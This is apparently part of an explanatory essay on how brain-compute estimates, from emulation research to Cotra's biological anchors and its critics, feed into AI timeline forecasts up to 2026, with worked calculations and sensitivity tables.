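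One part of the report estimates that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 FLOP/s, based on 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, while Schons gives 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The lower figure probably leaves out the synapses. Five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments at 1.2 million FLOP/s each take 6 million FLOP/s, more than the top of the per-neuron range, and Zanichelli and colleagues say synapses often account for most of the computation.

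Even Schons's higher figure works out to only about 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron. The neurons simulated on Fugaku used roughly 200 times as much, which is plausible because they were far more detailed. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron, or something even more complex.

They also expect large savings from updating synapses only when spikes arrive. Some specialised chips already work this way. The largest system they mention, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons but only about 110 synapses per neuron.

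### What researchers checked the models against

A network of random connections would run at about the same speed whether or not it behaved like a brain. These runs show that existing computers can handle the equations, but we need separate tests of whether the equations describe the brain accurately. The best test so far involved a much smaller brain.

In 2024 Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly brain based on FlyWire, a map of the connections among its roughly 140,000 neurons. According to Schons, they sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. The results matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced feeding and grooming. But the researchers had silenced most of the model brain to keep it from interfering, and the model does not fly, court or learn. Zanichelli and colleagues also consider such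 models successful at predicting how particular circuits respond, though Shiu co-wrote their report.

The mouse cortex model takes its cell properties and connections from the Allen Institute's databases, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We Study the Brain* (2025). Building it from measured parts does not establish that the assembled cortex behaves like a mouse's. Its builders present it as a tool for testing ideas about diseases such as epilepsy, and Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, calls it "only the first step".

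The researchers behind the Fudan model extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own team, at a resolution far too coarse to show single cells. *Optimal signal transmission and timescale diversity in a model of human brain* (2024) explains how a smaller version, with 9.45 million neurons, is matched to brain scans. Each of 378 brain areas is a random network, and the researchers adjust its settings until the simulated scan signal fits the measured one. Each signal reflects changes in blood oxygen and covers 25,000 model neurons on average, which means many different settings could produce the same fit. Agreement with these scans is also not an independent test, because the model was fitted to them.

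**CerebroSim.** Feng and colleagues simulated an epileptic brain and a normal one, and compared the spikes of 5,638 neurons in the two. As the team expected, neurons in the epileptic brain fired less regularly. The team acknowledges that the output of such simulations doesn't seem to match real brain scans, and hopes better models of blood flow will resolve the mismatch.

Izhikevich's model produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in recordings of real brains. This is a weak test of the model, because very different circuits can produce the same rhythm.

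Stricter tests are starting to appear. Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench, a benchmark that gives a model 10 seconds of recorded activity from a larval zebrafish and scores how well it predicts the next 30 seconds for each of more than 70,000 neurons. The recordings capture only about one frame per second, so they miss individual spikes. Other researchers propose putting a simulated animal in a virtual body and checking whether its behaviour differs from a real animal's, but this is still mostly an idea.

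### If a well-measured animal could not be reproduced

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which critics of brain emulation often cite because nobody has reproduced it, is not well measured. Schons reports that the best recordings cover about half its neurons while it is held still and less than a third while it moves, because its head swings too quickly to follow. A wiring map also leaves out much of what determines how strongly one cell affects another. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that models trained purely on the worm's neural activity would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist.

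Even complete recordings might not be enough. Suppose that neurons A and B always fire together and both connect to C, whose voltage then rises by 5 millivolts. A might contribute 1 millivolt and B 4, or the other way round, and recordings alone can't show which. Silencing A would show how much B contributes by itself. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch neurons on and off, as well as recordings.

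So missing data can explain the worm models' failures without assuming that the biology is uncomputable. To test this, researchers could give the same type of model more and more data. If its errors keep shrinking, it was short of data. If they level off well above the variation between trials in the same animal, the model is probably leaving something out.

The next step would be to try finer levels of detail, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest. If a finer model succeeded, the animal would lack scale separation at the coarser level, but the model's success would be evidence that the animal's behaviour is computable. Only failure at every level of detail would begin to be evidence against computability, and nobody can yet test the finest levels. Simulations that track individual atoms usually cover less than a microsecond, and at most a few microseconds, while an ion channel may take milliseconds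 or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. For now, if every practical model failed to reproduce the behaviour of a well-measured worm, we would therefore learn much more about scale separation than about computability.

### Computing, scanning or recording

Zanichelli and colleagues think a shortage of data limits brain emulation more fundamentally than hardware does. Computers can already run models of insect brains, but researchers lack the measurements to set the models' parameters correctly.

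They are more optimistic about wiring than about the other kind of data. The cost of mapping a neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Mammals are harder because people have to correct the software's mistakes in tracing long, branching cells. One group reports that its new AI system, PATHFINDER, makes this correction 84 times faster on high-quality images. Mapping also uses dead tissue, so researchers can take as long as they need.

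Neural activity has to be recorded in a living animal. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The closest attempts recorded about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, usually with methods too slow to catch every spike. The record in mice is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

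Zanichelli and colleagues hope to get around this by learning to predict what a neuron does from its structure and molecules. There is some evidence that this can work, since researchers showed in 2021 that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Zanichelli's group proposes to work out such rules in worms, flies and zebrafish, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then apply them to scans of larger brains. If the rules do not carry over to mammals, a complete wiring map would still leave most of the model's settings unknown.

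Schons's cost estimates also suggest that data is a bigger obstacle than computing power. By simple extrapolation from current methods, he estimates that a first wiring map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion, while Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a top supercomputer. Data that combines wiring and activity from the same animal is scarcer still. One project collecting such data has recorded 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish and scanned the same brain, and it has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

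## How brain estimates enter forecasts of AI timelines

Some forecasters treat emulation as a route to AI, since a working copy of a human brain would be an artificial system as capable as a person. Others use the brain only as a benchmark, estimating how much computation it does and asking when developers will have enough to match its performance by some other method. This second kind of forecast depends on the computing power needed to do the tasks a brain can do, which can be many orders of magnitude lower than the power needed to emulate one, the estimate used in the first kind.

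### Emulation as a route to AI

An emulation needs no training run, because the original brain's growth and experience have already set its connections. Nobody would have to discover how intelligence works to build one, but someone would have to scan a brain and turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg's 2014 model put the median date for this at 2059 or 2064, later than the median dates in the AI forecasts below.

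Running emulations would also take a lot of computing power. By Schons's estimate, each needs about 10^19 FLOP/s, so a cluster that delivered 10^20 FLOP/s could run ten of them in real time. If some other kind of AI could match a person with 10^15 FLOP/s, the same cluster could run 100,000 copies of it.

If human-level AI arrived before brain emulation, it might speed emulation up. Software already traces neurons in brain scans, though cutting and imaging the tissue would still take time. For emulation to come first, machine learning would have to stall for decades while neuroscience advanced quickly, so emulation is a poor basis for predicting when machines will match people.

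### Forecasts from hardware parity

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence in about 2010. He estimated how many operations a brain performs each second, extended the trend in computer prices, and found the year when a computer of that speed would become affordable. Kurzweil used the same approach, estimating that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He has long predicted human-level AI in 2029.

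Carlsmith notes that Moravec and Kurzweil both knew a fast computer does nothing without the right software. Moravec argued that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI", and Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software. They expected the programs to follow once the hardware was cheap.

By 2020, a V100 chip that cost about $10,000 could perform 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly Moravec's later figure for a brain, and the supercomputer Fugaku was about 20 times faster than Kurzweil's figure. This hardware was not enough by itself, because nobody had software that could make either machine do everything a person can.

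In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, expected transformative AI around 2060, decades after Moravec's date. He still finds Moravec's forecast impressive compared with the views of the many people who thought such machines too remote to consider.

Machine learning made it possible to estimate roughly what the missing software would cost, because training uses computation and data to produce programs that nobody knows how to write by hand. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about five million games against itself. Forecasters can therefore estimate when developers will be able to afford the compute to train such software, instead of the compute to run it.

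### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She started from Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, so she assumed that a model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time needed to process three or four words.

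Running compute does not determine training compute, so Cotra used several biological quantities as guesses, which she called anchors.

**The lifetime anchor** assumes that a machine can learn about as efficiently as a child. A person takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to grow from a baby to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, because artificial networks need far more experience than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also inherit expectations about faces, objects and language that a network would have to learn.

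This gave a median of 10^27 FLOP. She then reduced the probability of the lowest figures, reasoning that companies could already afford training runs of that size and would have built a transformative model if such runs were enough. This correction raised the median to about 10^28 FLOP.

**The neural network anchors** assume a network that runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The training compute is

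*F* × *H* × *N*

where *F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and *N* is the number of training examples. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but a model that learns how to master a new profession might need months of experience for each example.

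Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons. The median for the medium horizon is about nine hours, or 3.2 × 10^4 seconds, and her median for training compute implies about 10^14 examples:

10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP

She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. Suppose a fraction *q* of the training examples can come from one-second tasks, the same fraction of the remainder from ten-second tasks, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. If *q* is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If *q* is 0.2, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computation.

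**The genome anchor** keeps the brain's running compute but replaces the number of parameters with the 750 million bytes of information in the human genome. Evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut. Cotra doubted that they could do this quickly. A network with so few parameters would perform more than ten million FLOP per parameter every second, while she expected an ordinary network to perform at most 1,000.

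**The evolution anchor** counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, roughly 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra took the average ancestor to be a tiny worm that performs 10^4 FLOP/s and assumed that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

At this rate, the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar to play StarCraft would equal a hundredth of a second of evolution. Evolution produced no comparable skill that quickly, so Cotra thought engineers could probably do much better.

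| Anchor | Median training compute in FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | No figure | 10% |

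The weights are Cotra's own judgements. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI swaps two of them, giving 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one.

### From training compute to a date

Cotra turned these amounts into dates by extending three trends, which Epoch AI summarises. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

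A simplified calculation for the medium horizon shows how the forecast produces dates. AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP cost about $1 million, or about 10^17 FLOP per dollar. By 2025, the price of computing should have fallen to a quarter of that level, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Algorithms should also have become four times as efficient, which lowers the requirement from 3 × 10^34 to 7.5 × 10^33 FLOP. That is still about 19 million times, or 7.3 orders of magnitude, more than $1 billion would buy.

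Together, the three trends multiply what a project can do by about 2.5 each year, which is 0.39 orders of magnitude. At that rate, closing the gap of 7.3 orders of magnitude takes about 19 years (7.3/0.39), until about 2044, or slightly later if spending reaches its limit first.

Cotra's full model uses probability distributions for the training requirement and combines all the anchors. It gave about an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

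In 2022 Cotra moved her own median ten years earlier, to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She now thought AI could transform the world by automating most AI research, even if it could not yet do most other work, so smaller models and shorter horizons seemed more likely to be enough. The change did not come from any new measurement of the brain.

### Do brains and machines spend computation in the same way?

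The best-known criticism of Cotra's method is *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argues that the method repeats Moravec's mistake. His central objection is that "the resource gets consumed differently" in brains and in machines, so the amount one uses is weak evidence of how much the other needs.

For example, a person might take ten minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain does 6 × 10^17 FLOP in that time, but a computer needs at most a few hundred simple operations. The difference can also go the other way, as with GPT-3, which was trained on a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading.

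Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who, in about 2006, estimated the computation needed for AI from the computation needed to rerun evolution. Gradient descent later turned out to train networks with far less computation. He expected something similar to happen to Cotra's estimate. He thought that if AI arrived as late as 2040, it would be through a method nobody yet knew, and the parameter counts of 2020 would be irrelevant.

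He also doubted that the methods of 2020 would work at any scale. He suspected that a GPT model as large as a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4.

In reply, Karnofsky argues that the anchors are useful as a soft upper limit. If brute-force training becomes affordable in 2050, somebody may have built transformative AI that way by then, or earlier by a cheaper method. A cheaper method would make the date earlier, so the limit does not depend on whether anyone finds one. The argument works only if brute-force training can succeed, which Karnofsky considered "tentative and probably true" and Yudkowsky considered probably false.

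The reply also limits what the anchors can show, since an upper limit of 2050 is no reason to think that AI will not arrive in 2030. Karnofsky accepts this and says the report should not change the minds of people who have other reasons to expect AI soon. But Cotra presented her dates as a rough central estimate, because practical obstacles she had left out might cause delays. In a later online discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one participant says Open Philanthropy's median around 2020 was roughly 30 years, and recalls that only Cotra's report gave that figure.

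Yudkowsky finds the 30-year figure itself suspicious. He cites a half-joking rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years in the future. In his view, a model with so many adjustable numbers could easily have ended up at the answer people find comfortable. Karnofsky replies that past forecasts do not follow the rule closely and that he and others drew quite different dates from the same report. This is a fair reply to the rule, but it does not answer the worry about adjustable numbers, since the horizon alone can change the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

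Yudkowsky gave few dates of his own. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

### What went wrong with the 2050 forecast

By 2026, a median in the 2050s looked much too late to most people who followed AI closely. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from that year, attributes the error mainly to Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's later data suggest a factor of three.

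Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work directly towards a goal that nobody had reached. Astral Codex Ten argues that progress is faster at the frontier than on an old, easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

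Growth in "effective compute" is the growth in physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithms. It was about 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra expected 3.6-fold, according to Astral Codex Ten. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 give only 2.5-fold, but she expected faster growth before then.

In 2023 Tom Davidson updated the method by adding a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

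Training runs have now passed the original lifetime figure. Google's PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, more than the 10^24 that a brain performs in 32 years by Carlsmith's estimate, and it was not transformative. The 10.7-fold annual growth includes 3.6-fold growth in physical compute. At the 3.6-fold rate, training runs would grow from GPT-3's roughly 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. This is plausible, because a cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% of its peak speed.

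Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so the right comparison is with effective compute. Six years of 10.7-fold growth from 10^23 gives about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 15 times the median for the lifetime anchor and about one 67th of the median for the short horizon. If the same growth continued, effective compute would reach these medians in the following years:

| Anchor | Shortfall in 2026 | Year reached |
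|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 1.8 orders of magnitude | 2028 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 5.3 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 8.8 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 11.8 | 2037 |

These calculations explain why the choice of anchor now seems less important than it did. The short-horizon and evolution anchors are ten orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about 10 years to cross at 10.7-fold growth a year and 25 years at 2.5-fold. The calculations are not forecasts, because spending cannot keep growing so quickly for a decade, and the measured gains in algorithms may not apply to transformative AI.

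Under Cotra's short-horizon anchor, a model can learn mainly from quick predictions and then apply its skills to much longer work, so success at hour-long tasks is, if anything, evidence for the anchor. Astral Codex Ten considers the anchor refuted because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the world, but this confuses the length of a task with the horizon used in training.

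The retrospective gives Yudkowsky partial credit. He was right to expect AI sooner than 2050, but no new approach has yet replaced large neural networks, and effective compute has remained a useful measure of progress. His prediction that GPT models would level off has not been cleanly tested, because the systems of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in more than size. Around 2024, developers began to let models use much more computation on each answer.

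Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, had complained that Cotra's long report depended on a few trends she had hardly studied. He thought the most important was the falling price of computing, and mentioned algorithms almost in passing. He was right to focus on these trends, but the price of computing was not the most important one.

### How far an error in the brain estimate moves the date

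When effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, an error in the required amount changes the date by

years = orders of magnitude of error / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, spans four orders of magnitude. Suppose effective training compute grows 15-fold a year, for example because physical compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. If the training requirement is proportional to the brain estimate, moving from one end of the range to the other shifts the forecast date by 4/log₁₀ 15 = 4/1.18 ≈ 3.4 years.

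This holds for the lifetime and genome anchors. For the neural network anchors the effect is almost twice as large in orders of magnitude, because a larger brain estimate means both a larger model and more data to train it. Cotra assumes that the number of training examples grows as the 0.8th power of the number of parameters. Ten times the running compute then requires 10^1.8, or about 63 times, the training compute, so a difference of four orders of magnitude in the brain estimate becomes 7.2 in training compute. The evolution anchor barely depends on the estimate for the human brain, because most of the computation it counts took place in the nervous systems of worms.

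| Growth in effective compute each year | Shift in date, lifetime and genome anchors | Shift in date, neural network anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 3.4 years | 6.1 years |
| 10.7-fold | 3.9 years | 7.0 years |
| 2.5-fold | 10 years | 18 years |
| 1.3-fold | 35 years | 63 years |

The forecast date is therefore insensitive to the brain estimate only while growth is fast. If physical compute stopped growing and algorithms improved as slowly as Cotra had assumed, growth would fall to 1.3-fold a year. Suppose that 15-fold growth a year lasts three more years and then drops to that rate. The first three years would cover 3.5 of the four orders of magnitude, and the last half an order would take another four years. If fast growth ended today, covering the whole difference would take 35 years.

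Spending on training has grown much faster than the economy, so its growth must slow at some point. After that, a computing requirement 100 times larger could mean a delay of decades. The formula also assumes that limited computation is what holds AI back. If developers lacked suitable data or ways to judge long tasks, more compute would not bring the date closer. If no finite amount of computation were enough, the formula would give no date.

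### What forecasters rely on in 2026

Recent forecasts rely more on what AI systems can do than on what brains do. The most common measure is the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It differs from Cotra's horizon, which describes how quickly a model gets feedback in training.

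Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that if time horizons double every 170 days, AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. Four years allows 8.6 doublings, an increase of nearly 400 times, which implies a starting point of about 25-minute tasks. The post suggests that automation might begin to speed up AI research substantially once AI can complete month-long tasks at that reliability.

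The growth rate again matters most. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, the same 8.6 doublings take three years instead of four.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses time horizons in a larger model to predict when a company will have an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Like Cotra's model, it estimates how much effective compute this will take, but it bases the estimate on time horizons. In a 2026 update, the group also considered how much AI speeds up research and how much revenue AI companies earn, and its predicted dates became slightly earlier.

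Each kind of evidence has its own weakness.

- **Time horizons** are becoming hard to measure. In May 2026 METR called its results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasters also have to guess which horizon is enough. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures team's guess that AI would begin to improve itself seriously at between a few weeks and a few months.
- **Research speed-up** bears directly on whether AI will accelerate its own development. If AI made research ten times faster, ten years of progress would take one. But writing code faster helps less if researchers then have to wait for computers to run their experiments.
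- **Revenue** shows what customers find useful enough to pay for. It can also rise because more firms adopt existing systems, even if the systems do not improve.

Brain estimates have little weight in these near-term forecasts because a figure that is uncertain by a factor of 10,000 adds little to direct measurements of the tasks AI can do and how fast that is changing. Yudkowsky's objection also does not apply to forecasts based on trends in time horizons, because they do not depend on brains and machines using computation in the same way.

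The brain can still serve as a rough check. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky highlights a claim that relies on few of Cotra's assumptions, which is that AI models will probably reach a size comparable to the human brain within a decade or so. If AI exceeded the higher brain estimates for both running and training compute but was still far behind people at most tasks, forecasters would have reason to think that it lacked something other than scale.

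Estimates of the compute needed to run a human-level system also help predict what would happen after the first one is built. A 10^20 FLOP/s cluster could run 100,000 such systems if each needed 10^15 FLOP/s, but only 1,000 if each needed 10^17, and the effect on the economy would be very different in the two cases.

### What uncomputability would change

If the brain did something uncomputable, forecasters would need to raise the chance that transformative AI never arrives by this route, not their estimate of the FLOP required. In Cotra's model, this possibility falls within the 10% she reserved for requirements beyond the evolution anchor, a case in which she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century. The 10% also covers more ordinary problems, such as training methods that fail to find a good network.

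Cotra thought that someone could reasonably raise the 10% to 25%, but saw no good case for 50%. Raising it to 25% and reducing the other weights in proportion lowers the chance of transformative AI before 2050 from 47% to 39%, and the chance before 2100 from 78% to 65%. The median moves from 2052 to later in the century. An argument for uncomputability could therefore change a forecast considerably, but only if it applied to the tasks transformative AI must do.

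The Gödel argument hardly applies to Cotra's revised standard, which is mostly the automation of AI research. A machine could do that research even if Lucas and Penrose were right about people's ability to recognise Gödel sentences as true.

If uncomputable processes contributed to understanding in general, machines should reach a limit on tasks that require understanding, however much compute developers add. Time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours, which is evidence against a limit on tasks of those lengths. Nobody has tested projects that take a person years, so a limit could still appear there.

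A forecast based on time horizons assumes only that the trend will continue, and makes no assumption about whether the brain is computable. If valuable work required something uncomputable, the trend would level off, but a shortage of money, data or suitable training tasks could have the same effect. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to find tasks on which machines stopped improving even with more of all three, and then show that people succeed at those tasks by means that no program could imitate.
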